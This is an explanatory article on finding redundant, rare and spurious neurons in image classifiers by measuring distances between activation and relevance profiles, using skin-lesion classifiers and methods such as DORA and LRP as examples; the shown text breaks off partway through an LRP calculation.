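# Finding redundant, rare and spurious neurons by measuring distances between them

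## What is compared, and what a flagged neuron may be

A neural network that classifies images contains hundreds or thousands of small computing units called neurons. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each one responds to. To find out what a neuron responds to, we can record how each neuron in one part of the network behaves over a fixed set of images, measure how far apart the records are, and examine the neurons whose records nearly match or are far from all the others. Neurons with nearly matching records may be duplicating each other's work. A neuron whose record is far from the others probably responds to something unusual. In a medical network, this might be an uncommon sign of disease or something irrelevant, such as a sticking plaster beside the patient's mole.

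Much of this research uses skin-cancer classifiers, for which the plaster is a real problem. Such a network takes a close-up photograph of a skin lesion and returns a score for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and for one or more other diagnoses. The training photographs usually come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive.

### From an image to one number per neuron

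A network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. In a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, a layer consists of channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called its activation map. The values are high where the filter's pattern occurs.

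Whole grids are awkward to compare because a plaster can be in the left corner of one photograph and the right corner of the next. The usual remedy is pooling, which reduces each grid to its largest value (max-pooling) or its average (average-pooling). The two can differ a lot. If a small plaster produces 9.8 in one cell of a 14-by-14 grid and zero everywhere else, max-pooling gives 9.8 and average-pooling gives 0.05. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind one of the main methods for finding outlier neurons, says that the choice depends on the analyst's purpose and does not alter the network.

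In this setting, a "neuron" is a channel whose map has been pooled to a single number, and that number is the neuron's activation on the image. The activation depends on everything the network computes between the raw pixels and that point. A neuron near the input therefore tends to respond to edges or colours, while one in a late layer can respond to something as complex as the ragged border of a lesion. For this reason, outlier searches are mostly run on late layers.

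Activation measures how strongly a neuron responds, but later layers may not use the response. Relevance is the neuron's share of one chosen output score on one image. Attribution methods compute it. For example, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. A neuron's relevance depends on which output is chosen. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) examines a skin-lesion classifier in which a neuron for blue band-aids contributed strongly to the answer "other" (anything except melanoma), while a neuron for the measuring scale in the photograph contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

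### The profile matrix and the steps that follow

The n-by-m profile matrix A holds the activations of a layer's m neurons on n images, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Each column is the activation profile of one neuron. The matrix R has the same layout but holds relevances, so its columns are relevance profiles. Here is an invented A for five photographs and four neurons.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
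|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with irregular streaks | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second melanoma with irregular streaks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma with a blue-white veil | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless mole beside a blue band-aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless mole, nothing else in view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between two neurons is computed from their columns, commonly as one minus the cosine of the angle between the columns. This distance is 0 when one column is a scaled-up copy of the other and 1 when the two neurons never respond to the same image. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are 0.04 apart, and every other pair is at distance 1. These distances form the m-by-m matrix D, which is 4-by-4 in the example. The layer that Dreyer and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, and so 130,816 pairs.

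Rows can be compared too. That gives an n-by-n table of distances between images, useful for finding odd photographs instead of odd neurons. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use both directions on the same classifiers. (In their formula for the neuron version one symbol, D, stands for the profiles as well as for the distances. Keeping A, R and D apart avoids the muddle.)

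The whole procedure for neurons runs as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a set of inputs and a kind of profile, and fill in A or R.
2. Compute D from the columns.
3. Project D onto a plane, so that each neuron becomes a point and similar neurons lie near each other. UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours near, is a popular tool.
4. Pick out the isolated points, either by eye or with an outlier score such as the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.
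5. Look at the images that drive the flagged neurons hardest, and judge what the neurons respond to.

Pahde and colleagues did this with relevance profiles from a melanoma classifier and found two isolated groups of neurons on the map. One group responded to rulers in the photographs and the other to a bluish tint.

The choice of inputs in step 1 affects what the comparison finds. Pahde and colleagues used only melanoma images for this search, because a mixture of diagnoses tends to produce clusters that match the diagnoses. A profile also records a neuron's behaviour only on the n chosen inputs. In the table above, neurons 3 and 4 would both look dead if the third and fourth photographs were missing. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats two neurons with matching activation signatures as identical "on the sample", and takes the match only as a hint that one of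 them may be superfluous there. It also sets aside neurons that never fire on the sample and neurons that always do, since their signatures don't help tell neurons apart.

### Three readings of close and far

Neurons 1 and 2 both respond to irregular streaks, a pigment pattern that is a sign of melanoma. Either one looks *redundant*, meaning that other neurons already supply its information or function. Neuron 3 responds to a blue-white veil, a hazy bluish area over part of a lesion and another valid sign of melanoma. It is *rare* because it encodes a valid concept that few other neurons in the layer encode, and in this small layer no others do. "Rare" refers to the number of neurons that encode the concept, while a neuron that fires on few images is called "rarely active". Neuron 4 responds to band-aids. It is *spurious* because band-aids were correlated with one diagnosis in the training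 photographs but have no bearing on whether a lesion is cancer.

The example is invented, but its concepts come from a real classifier. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for irregular streaks and blue-white veil in one layer of their classifier, along with neurons for blue band-aids (neuron 508), the measuring scale (neuron 403) and reddened skin (neuron 272).

In D, neuron 3 is at distance 1 from every other neuron, and so is neuron 4. Swapping their columns in the table leaves D unchanged. No projection or outlier score computed from D alone can therefore separate the useful medical sign from the sticking plaster, because D records only how far apart neurons are. "Outlier neuron" is the neutral term for a neuron that a detection rule marks as far from the others, and calling it rare or spurious takes knowledge of the task. Bykov and colleagues hypothesised that outliers include neurons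 for spurious concepts. They found that outliers often did encode something undesirable, but that some had learned a unique concept the task needed. Pahde and colleagues likewise warn that unusual behaviour can be clinically valid reasoning that the network seldom uses, and they leave the judgement to medical experts.

A neuron that is close to another is not necessarily redundant either, if redundant means removable. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) separates these two properties. It calls a unit redundant when its activity is a linear combination of the activities of others in the layer, and prunable when removing it barely changes the network's output. The paper constructs a network in which every neuron in a layer has an exact duplicate, yet deleting one changes the output. The two copies have large outgoing weights that nearly cancel, but only while both copies are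 present.

The converse failure happens as well. Add a fifth neuron to the table with an activation of 5 on the veil photograph and 5 on the band-aid photograph. Its column is the exact sum of columns 3 and 4, so it adds no information, but it sits at a distance of 0.29 from each of them and would not pass for a duplicate of either. (It is also a small instance of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated concepts.)

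The three labels can also overlap. A neuron is redundant because of how it relates to its neighbours, and spurious because of how it relates to the task. If a layer had thirty band-aid neurons, all of them would be both redundant and spurious, and they would be close together, with none isolated. Pahde and colleagues report a similar effect in practice, where an artefact that dominates what the network has learned may not show up as an outlier.

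### What makes a correlation spurious

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, even a perfect one, between the target and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, both in the world and in the photographs. If the aim is to classify a bird by its own characteristics, the background is a spurious feature, but if the aim were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. The survey calls correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, world-induced. Others are sampling-induced, which means they come from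 how someone collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry the photographer's signature.

The link between band-aids and benign lesions looks like a clear result of how the images were sampled. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted coloured patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they took from the ISIC archive, or 46%, and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They describe the patches as colour calibration charts, while other researchers call what appear to be the same objects band-aids. A network trained on these images can improve its accuracy by classifying any lesion with a patch as benign. Their network partly did this, and misdiagnoses rose significantly when they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports that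 the band-aids appear in a single benign class of the 2019 ISIC data, the ordinary mole, and that the likely result is a missed cancer.

In less clear cases, a person has to decide whether something is an artefact. A dermatologist's pen mark on the skin, for example, has a medical meaning but does not cause the lesion to be malignant. Pahde and colleagues count it as an artefact.

A spurious correlation in the data becomes a *shortcut* only when the model bases its decisions on it, and a network can encode an artefact without doing so. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two skin-cancer classifiers. One was trained with an artificial microscope lens inserted into 40% of the melanoma images, and the other was trained without the lens. When both were run on the same test photographs, some of which contained the lens, the early layers of both networks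 encoded it. In the network trained without the lens, it faded out from the fourth layer before the output. In the other, it continued to account for a large share of the variation up to the final score. So an early neuron can respond to an artefact, and count as spurious by its concept, even if the network's predictions do not depend on that artefact.

### Neurons to spare

A neuron can stand out by its distance from others only if many of those others are close together. Pahde and colleagues state that their search assumes over-parameterisation, meaning that the network has more parameters or neurons than its task requires, so several neurons can encode similar things. In a layer with only just enough neurons, each might do a different job. They would then all be far from each other, and distance would not distinguish any of them.

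Modern image classifiers are normally over-parameterised. Casper and colleagues note that they often have several orders of magnitude more free parameters than training examples, and that widening them further does not hurt their accuracy. They attribute this partly to an increase in redundant and prunable units as the network grows. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) describes an extreme form, in which random subsets of a very wide last layer act as nearly independent copies of the same representation.

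A network may not contain many similar neurons, though. Dreyer and colleagues measured more redundancy in larger and broader networks such as ResNet101, while in the narrower ResNet18 they found neurons more likely to serve several purposes at once. The survey on shortcuts reports that over-parameterised models are more susceptible to shortcuts, because such a model can memorise the few training images that break the shortcut and never learn the relevant features properly. The distance method may therefore be best suited to the networks where shortcuts are most likely.

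### What people want from the result

An engineer who wants to compress a network looks for neurons to delete or merge, and cares about how this affects the output. Neurons separated by a small distance are candidates, which the engineer tests by removing them and seeing whether predictions change. Casper and colleagues check how many individual predictions stay the same, because two networks can have equal accuracy while making different mistakes.

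Researchers use the map as an overview of a network. Dreyer and colleagues grouped the neurons of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by concept. They found over a hundred neurons related to dogs, which are much easier to read as one cluster than separately. The grouping also showed that no neuron encoded the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford.

Auditors who want to find shortcuts before a network reaches patients can search by distance without first naming the shortcut. A Concept Activation Vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space fitted to represent one concept, needs example images of that concept, so auditors cannot use CAVs to test for an artefact nobody has thought of. An outlier search can find such an artefact if the neuron that responds to it is an outlier.

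A network can remain sensitive to artefacts even after the neurons that respond to them are found and removed. Dreyer and colleagues identified such neurons by matching them to a list of named concepts. They marked 40 of the 512 neurons in their skin-lesion classifier as artefact-related and removed them. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%. But the pruned network stayed highly sensitive to the artefacts, and adding a reddish hue to photographs of non-melanoma lesions still cut accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artefacts pasted in at random strongly reduced the sensitivity.

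## Comparing neurons by their activations

The distance in the invented table of five photographs was one minus the cosine. Researchers also use several other distances, and the choice of distance can change which neurons are neighbours.

### Distances over a whole dataset

The most direct way to compare two neurons is to compare their activation profiles image by image. Bykov and colleagues first standardise each profile by subtracting the neuron's mean activation over the n images and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all profiles have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this step, a neuron whose activations run from 0 to 100 would be far from one whose activations run from 0 to 1, even if their activations rose and fell on the same images.

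Write a_i(t) for the standardised activation of neuron i on image t. The Minkowski distance adds up the gaps between two profiles:

d_M(i, j) = ( Σ_t |a_i(t) − a_j(t)|^p )^(1/p)

The analyst picks p, which is at least 1. With p = 1 the distance is the sum of the gaps, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. The higher p is, the more the largest gaps dominate the result.

The Pearson distance depends on the correlation ρ between the two profiles:

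d_P(i, j) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The Pearson distance is 0 for perfectly correlated neurons, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. The Spearman distance has the same formula, but ρ is the rank correlation, which uses each activation's rank among the n images instead of its size.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can give very different distances. Suppose one neuron's activations on five images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, and another's are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 50. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, because the fifth image dominates the calculation, and the distance is 0.05. The Spearman correlation is 0, and the distance is 0.71. Bykov and colleagues regard robustness to such extreme values as Spearman's main advantage. When comparing neurons, this robustness can also be a drawback, because the one image that drives both of them to 50 may be the best evidence of what they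 respond to.

Pearson and Euclidean distance, on the other hand, rank pairs of neurons identically once the profiles are standardised. To see why, expand the square:

Σ_t (a_i(t) − a_j(t))² = Σ_t a_i(t)² + Σ_t a_j(t)² − 2 Σ_t a_i(t) a_j(t)

The first two sums on the right each equal n − 1, because each standard deviation is 1, and the last sum equals (n − 1)ρ. The total is 2(n − 1)(1 − ρ). Squared Euclidean distance is therefore a fixed multiple of one minus the correlation, so using both measures adds no information. This is why Bykov and colleagues used p = 1 in their main comparisons, although p = 2 had done slightly better in a trial.

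One minus the correlation ranks pairs in the same order as Bykov and colleagues' formula, which takes a square root. But it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Solo (2019) proves this in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* and calls the violation "gross". For example, three profiles with mean 0 can have the second at 45 degrees to the first, and the third at 45 degrees to the second and 90 degrees to the first. One minus the correlation is then 0.29 for each of the two short steps and 1 for the direct route, so the detour is shorter. With Bykov and colleagues' formula, the steps are 0.38 each and the direct route is 0.71, which satisfies the inequality.

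Solo is concerned with clustering. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, but X is far from Z, it makes little sense to put all three in one group. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) shows that one minus the cosine has the same defect and the same cure. The defect doesn't matter for listing each neuron's nearest neighbours, but it can matter for methods that use the sizes of the distances, as most outlier scores do.

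### Opposite, constant and rarely active neurons

A correlation can be negative, so the analyst has to decide where to put two neurons that do opposite things, such as one that responds to bright photographs and one that responds to dark ones. The signed distance √((1 − ρ)/2) puts them as far apart as possible. The absolute distance √(1 − ρ²) puts them at 0. van Dongen and Enright prove that both obey the triangle inequality, provided that in the absolute case a profile and its mirror image count as one object. (The simpler formula 1 − |ρ| does not obey it, as Solo shows.)

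Whether the distance should ignore sign depends on the purpose. A later layer can multiply an activation by a negative weight, so the "dark" neuron supplies the same information as the "bright" one, and an engineer looking for redundant neurons would want them at distance 0. Someone mapping concepts would want to keep dark and bright apart. Bykov and colleagues use the signed form.

Many layers end with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In such a layer, two neurons that never fire together are negatively correlated, even though they aren't perfect opposites. Neurons 3 and 4 in the table of photographs each responded to only one photograph, a different one for each, so the cosine between them was 0. Their Pearson correlation is −0.25, because each is slightly below its own average whenever the other fires. If the table had 95 more photographs on which neither neuron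 responded, the correlation would shrink to −0.01, while the cosine would still be 0. Pearson distances between such neurons therefore depend partly on how many images in the dataset activate neither of them. At a correlation of −0.25, the absolute distance is 0.97, so by this measure two neurons that never fire together are slightly closer than two unrelated ones.

A neuron with the same activation on every image has a standard deviation of 0, so standardising it would mean dividing by zero. Its Pearson and Spearman distances to other neurons are undefined, and the analyst has to drop it or choose other images.

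Rarely active neurons cause a less visible problem. Suppose a neuron fires on one image out of 50,000 and is zero on the rest. After standardising, its activation on that image is about 224 standard deviations above its mean, whether the raw value was 10 or 0.001. Its correlation with any other neuron then depends only on that image, and equals the other neuron's standardised activation there divided by about 224. Even a neuron that responds strongly to the image, at 5 standard deviations above its mean, has a correlation of only 0.02 with the rare neuron, and a distance of 0.70.

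Correlation over a whole dataset therefore tends to make rarely active neurons look rare, regardless of what they respond to. Because the rarely active neuron seldom fires, it ends up far from every neuron that does not fire on the same single image. A detection rule could flag it as an outlier even if ten other neurons encoded a closely related concept.

### The Extreme-Activation distance

People who interpret a neuron usually look at the few images that drive it hardest. The Extreme-Activation (EA) distance of Bykov and colleagues compares two neurons on those images alone. It goes as follows:

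1. Standardise every neuron's activations over the dataset.
2. Split the dataset into blocks of equal size.
3. For each neuron, take the image in each block that activates it most. These images are the neuron's natural activation-maximising inputs, "natural" because they are real pictures.
4. Average every neuron's activation over each neuron's set of inputs. Write μ(j | i) for the mean activation of neuron j on the inputs of neuron i.
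5. Collect these averages into vectors, called representation activation vectors, and measure the angle between them.

The dataset is split into blocks because the single most activating image can be misleading. Bykov and colleagues plot the activations of the "Siberian husky" output neuron in ResNet18, a common image classifier, across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The most activating image belongs to the class "dogsled", since a team of sled dogs activates the neuron more strongly than one husky does. Images with snowy backgrounds also activate it strongly. With many blocks, the neuron's set contains a range of strongly activating images instead of one outlier. Larger blocks make the selected images more extreme, from arbitrary images when each block holds one image to only the top image when a single block holds the whole dataset.

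In the pairwise version, each vector has two entries. The vector for neuron i is (μ(i | i), μ(j | i)), the responses of both neurons to i's inputs. The vector for neuron j is (μ(i | j), μ(j | j)), their responses to j's inputs. The distance is

d_EA(i, j) = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose neuron i averages 4 on its own inputs and neuron j averages 3 on them, while on j's inputs the averages are 3 and 4. The vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the distance is √(0.04/2) = 0.14. If neither neuron responds to the other's inputs, the vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the cosine is 0 and the distance is 0.71. Larger distances arise when each neuron falls below its own average on the other's inputs. With (4, −1) and (−1, 4), the distance is 0.86.

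For the husky neuron, the angles roughly reflect how similar the classes look. Its vector almost coincides with the vector for "Alaskan malamute", a similar breed, and is at right angles to the vector for "aircraft carrier".

The vectors also hold information that the distance loses. For example, one neuron might respond to dogs in general and another to huskies. The dog neuron fires on all the husky neuron's images, but the husky neuron rarely fires on the dog neuron's. The vectors might be (4, 0) and (4, 4), at a distance of 0.38. The four averages would show that one concept contains the other, which the distance alone could not.

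The layer-wise version describes a neuron by the entire layer's response to its inputs. In a layer of m neurons, the vector for neuron i has m entries, μ(1 | i) to μ(m | i), and the distance formula is unchanged. Two neurons that don't respond to each other's images can be fairly close if their images activate the same other neurons. For instance, the inputs of a cat neuron and a dog neuron might both activate the layer's fur and whisker neurons. However, the distance depends on which neurons the layer contains. If thirty of them respond to band-aids, a band-aid affects thirty entries of the vector and so has more influence on the distance.

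Bykov and colleagues call both versions metrics, but the pairwise one can break the triangle inequality. This happens, for example, when a polysemantic neuron responds at strength 4 to both cats and cars, a second neuron responds at 4 to cats only, and a third responds at 4 to cars only. Half of the polysemantic neuron's inputs are cats, so the cat neuron averages 2 across those inputs. The vectors for this pair are (4, 2) and (4, 4), and the distance is 0.16. By symmetry, the car neuron is also 0.16 from the polysemantic neuron. Yet the cat and car neurons are 0.71 apart, more than twice the 0.32 that the triangle inequality would allow.

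This can happen because each pair has its own two-dimensional vectors, so the three neurons don't share a common space. The layer-wise vectors do share one, and van Dongen and Enright's proof applies to them. In this three-neuron layer, the layer-wise distances are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.50, and the rule holds. Bykov and colleagues used the layer-wise version to search the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers for outliers.

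The mixed neuron shows a further limit, which Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. Step 4 averages over all of a neuron's inputs, so a neuron with two unrelated concepts gets a vector that points between them. This average hides the mixture, which would be visible in the spread of activations within the set.

They also concede that the method leaves out inputs that activate a neuron moderately or push it below its average, and that these inputs may matter for some networks. They think this simplification is easiest to justify when activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU.

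In a layer with a ReLU, though, step 3 works poorly for a rarely active neuron. Suppose there are 50 blocks and the neuron fires on only 10 images in all. In at least 40 blocks every image is tied at zero, so the "strongest" input is an arbitrary image. Standardised activations average close to 0 over arbitrary images, so these choices mostly add noise, but they add it for exactly the neurons that have few real inputs.

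In return, the EA distance comes with a small set of images that a person can inspect, unlike a Pearson correlation over 50,000 images. For example, the shared inputs show why the output neurons for "zebra" and "lionfish" in ResNet18 have a small angle between them. Both animals have black and white stripes.

### Inputs made from noise

All the distances so far require images that contain the concepts the network has learned, and an outside analyst may not have such images. Bykov and colleagues illustrate the problem with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text, using a dataset it did not publish. Neuron 744 in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model appears to respond to Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet images that activate the neuron most suggest the wrong concept. A natural EA distance computed on ImageNet would rely on these misleading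 images.

Their remedy is to generate the inputs using the network itself. They start with random noise, calculate how each small change to the picture would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the picture to increase it, and repeat for a few hundred steps. This produces a synthetic activation-maximising input, also known as a feature visualisation. For neuron 744, it does show Star Wars motifs, and a related technique that looks for matching text leads to the same interpretation.

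Optimising pixels directly tends to produce images that look like static. Bykov and colleagues therefore use a method by Olah and colleagues that builds the image from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier representation) and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales it between steps. Different random starts can produce different images, so Bykov and colleagues generate several for each neuron. The rest of the calculation is the same, with a pairwise and a layer-wise version. They call the procedure, from synthetic inputs to a list of outliers, Data-agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA).

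Making inputs for each neuron takes a lot of computing. For one layer of 512 neurons in ResNet18, five inputs per neuron at 500 steps each came to 1.28 million steps. For a larger network, the number of steps was cut to 150 per input to save time.

Standardising requires a mean and a standard deviation computed from a dataset, so the synthetic version uses raw activations. This makes it sensitive to each neuron's baseline. For example, if two neurons have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), adding 10 to every activation changes the vectors to (14, 10) and (10, 14). The distance drops from 0.71 to 0.16, although neither neuron has become more responsive to the other's inputs.

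The scale of the activations also affects the distance. If neuron j's activations were ten times as large, the pair (4, 3) and (3, 4) would become (4, 30) and (3, 40), and the distance would fall from 0.14 to 0.03. Two neurons could therefore look like near-duplicates because one of them has much larger activations. In a layer with a ReLU, where no raw activation is negative, the distance cannot exceed 0.71.

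Bykov and colleagues acknowledged the baseline problem but found that the angles are usually preserved in practice. They computed the pairwise natural and synthetic distances among the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet18 and measured the typical difference between the two kinds of distance. The difference shrank as they ran more optimisation steps and was smallest when the natural inputs came from large blocks, which yield the most extreme images. This fits the idea that a synthetic input acts like an exceptionally strong natural one, at least for this network's output neurons.

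### How far to trust synthetic inputs

Synthetic inputs do carry information about hidden neurons, though less than real images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on people, using channels from throughout Inception V1, another ImageNet classifier. Participants looked at pictures that strongly activate a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one picture, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic picture and 73% with a real one.

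The task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. It also measured what people can learn from the pictures, whereas DORA depends on the network's responses to them being informative, so a picture that people can't interpret could still produce a useful vector.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made synthetic inputs for the output neurons of Inception V1, fed them back into the network, and recorded the activations in every layer. They then measured how similar the activations for a synthetic cat, for example, were to those for real cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two real images of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between real images of different classes.

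The synthetic inputs scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for real cats than activations for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza were. Similarity rose in the last third, but was only partial over much of it. This is a greater concern for DORA in early and middle layers than in late ones, where Bykov and colleagues mostly apply it.

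Geirhos and colleagues also prove that if a function could be any neural network, knowing its maximum and minimum values and the inputs that produce them is not enough to guarantee a prediction of its value on a new input. It is not even enough to guarantee a prediction of whether that value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The guarantee exists only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much more predictable. But it also applies to EA distances, since two neurons can respond similarly to each other's most extreme inputs and differently to ordinary images.

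They advise using feature visualisations for exploring rather than confirming, and always alongside real images. They also show that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its accuracy on real images barely changes, which is a problem for an auditor who does not trust the supplier.

The most worrying results for DORA come from *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), which tested Fourier-based visualisations, the kind DORA uses. *VITAL* generated these images for ResNet50's classes and had the same network classify them. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of the images to the intended class. The figure was 15.5% for DenseNet121 and 60.1% for ConvNeXt, a more recent design. The optimisation had raised the intended class's score, but it had often raised another class's score further.

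An EA distance can still work despite some of this, since it needs a useful angle and not a correct classification. A second finding is a more serious problem. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations of ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. Real photographs formed five separate clusters, but the Fourier pictures for all five breeds fell on a single point, away from every real image. If the layer responds in nearly the same way to the synthetic inputs of different neurons, the neurons' layer-wise vectors will be nearly identical, partly because these pictures share repetitive patterns. The plot is a two-dimensional projection of five classes, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

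VITAL adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those of real reference images. For ResNet50, 99.9% of its pictures were classified correctly. But the reference images have to come from a dataset, and for a hidden neuron they are the real image patches that activate it most. For the Star Wars neuron, an analyst with only ImageNet would therefore be relying on the misleading pictures again. VITAL also takes two to three minutes per picture for a hidden neuron, so making one picture for each neuron in a layer of 512 would take roughly a day.

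### Do the distances match human judgement?

Which distance is better depends on what it should agree with. Bykov and colleagues chose human ideas of similarity as the standard, and they tested output neurons because each has a known class. They used eight networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and eight trained on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes.

For the human side they took four distances between class names. Three come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific:

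- Shortest-path distance is the number of steps l between two words in the hierarchy.
- Leacock-Chodorow distance is a logarithm of the path length. In the form that Bykov and colleagues give, the correction for the depth of the hierarchy cancels out and leaves log(l + 1).
- Wu-Palmer distance depends on how specific the closest shared category is. If two words both lie 10 steps below the top and their shared category lies 9 steps below it, the distance is 1 − 18/20 = 0.1. If the shared category lies only 2 steps down, the distance is 0.8.

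The fourth uses Word2Vec, a model that turns words into vectors based on the words that appear near them in text. The first two are nearly the same measure, because log(l + 1) ranks pairs in the same order as l does.

The comparison itself is a Mantel test. It takes two distance matrices over the same items and computes the correlation between their matching entries, which for ImageNet means 499,500 pairs of classes. The pairs are not independent, because each class appears in 999 of them, so the test judges significance by shuffling the order of the items in one matrix and recomputing. Bykov and colleagues averaged the four correlations for each network. Every result was significant at p < 0.001, and the averages over networks were as follows:

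| Distance | ImageNet networks | CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski, p = 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Natural EA, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Natural EA, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic EA, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Synthetic EA, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The layer-wise natural EA distance did best in all sixteen networks, but its lead over Pearson varied a lot. It scored 0.55 against Pearson's 0.53 in AlexNet, an early classifier, and 0.49 against 0.34 in Inception V3.

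The synthetic distance comes fairly close to plain Pearson without using any images, which makes it useful to someone who has no suitable images. Its layer-wise version scored below Pearson in fourteen of the sixteen networks, although in BEiT, one of the two exceptions, it led by 0.47 to 0.36. Bykov and colleagues describe the synthetic distance as on a par with distances that use data, which is a little generous.

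The comparison slightly favors the EA distances. They have settings to tune, such as the number of inputs, while Pearson has none, and Bykov and colleagues tuned them against the same four yardsticks on ResNet18, one of the eight ImageNet test networks. Leaving out ResNet18 barely changes the averages, which are still about 0.50 for layer-wise natural EA, 0.42 for Pearson and 0.40 for layer-wise synthetic EA across the other seven networks.

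A correlation of 0.5 means that the EA distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the human distances. A perfect correlation would not be desirable, because WordNet sorts things by meaning while a classifier sorts them by how they look. A network could reasonably treat zebras and lionfish as similar, for example, because both have stripes. Bykov and colleagues warn against treating agreement with WordNet as the goal, since a network can solve a task differently from people without relying on anything spurious.

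The larger gap is between output neurons and hidden ones, because training ties each output neuron to a named class but doesn't tie hidden neurons to anything named. A pattern such as irregular streaks in a mole may have no useful place in WordNet. A hidden neuron may also respond to several concepts or share one with many other neurons, and its activations often pass through a ReLU, which creates ties at zero. The layer-wise distance, which performed best in the test, is especially vulnerable to these differences. Its vector has exactly one entry per class in the output layer, but in a hidden layer the entries can include dozens of near-duplicates and neurons nobody understands.

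Bykov and colleagues' other controlled test also used output neurons. It checked whether the distances could pick out neurons for handwritten digits among neurons for everyday objects. For hidden layers, their evidence consists of individual neurons that they examined after the method flagged them, including several that detect watermarks. These cases show that searching with EA distances can lead to real findings, but not that two hidden neurons at a distance of 0.1 encode more similar concepts than two at 0.3. To test that, people would have to compare the images that most strongly activate each neuron in many pairs of hidden neurons, including pairs the method did not flag, and judge how similar they are.

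## Comparing neurons by their contribution to predictions

An activation profile shows how strongly a neuron responds to each image, but a strong response can leave the output unchanged. Later layers may give the response a weight of zero, cancel it by adding it in one place and subtracting it in another, or pass it to a neuron that stays off anyway. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found that the images that activate a neuron most are not always the ones on which the network uses it. For example, one channel in their ImageNet classifier fired on a picture of a remote control but received no relevance for the class "remote control".

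Relevance profiles compare neurons by their share of an output score, so the distances between neurons depend on how that share is calculated.

### Passing a score backwards

Take an invented network with three neurons in the layer of interest. They respond to irregular streaks, band-aids and hair, and their activations on one photograph are 2, 1 and 5. The next layer has two neurons, P and Q, and the melanoma score is P minus Q:

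P = 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 11

Q = 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 7

score = 11 − 7 = 4

The hair neuron has the largest activation, but it adds 5 to both P and Q, so its effects cancel. Without it, P would be 6, Q would be 2 and the score would still be 4.

LRP finds this by working backwards from the score. Write a_i for the activation of neuron i and w_ij for the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. The contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. If j has relevance R_j, the basic rule passes this much of it to i:

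R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

The relevance of neuron i is the total it receives from all neurons in the next layer. For the photograph above, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The output starts with a relevance equal to the score, 4. P contributed 11 to the score and Q contributed −7, so R_P = 11 and R_Q = −7.
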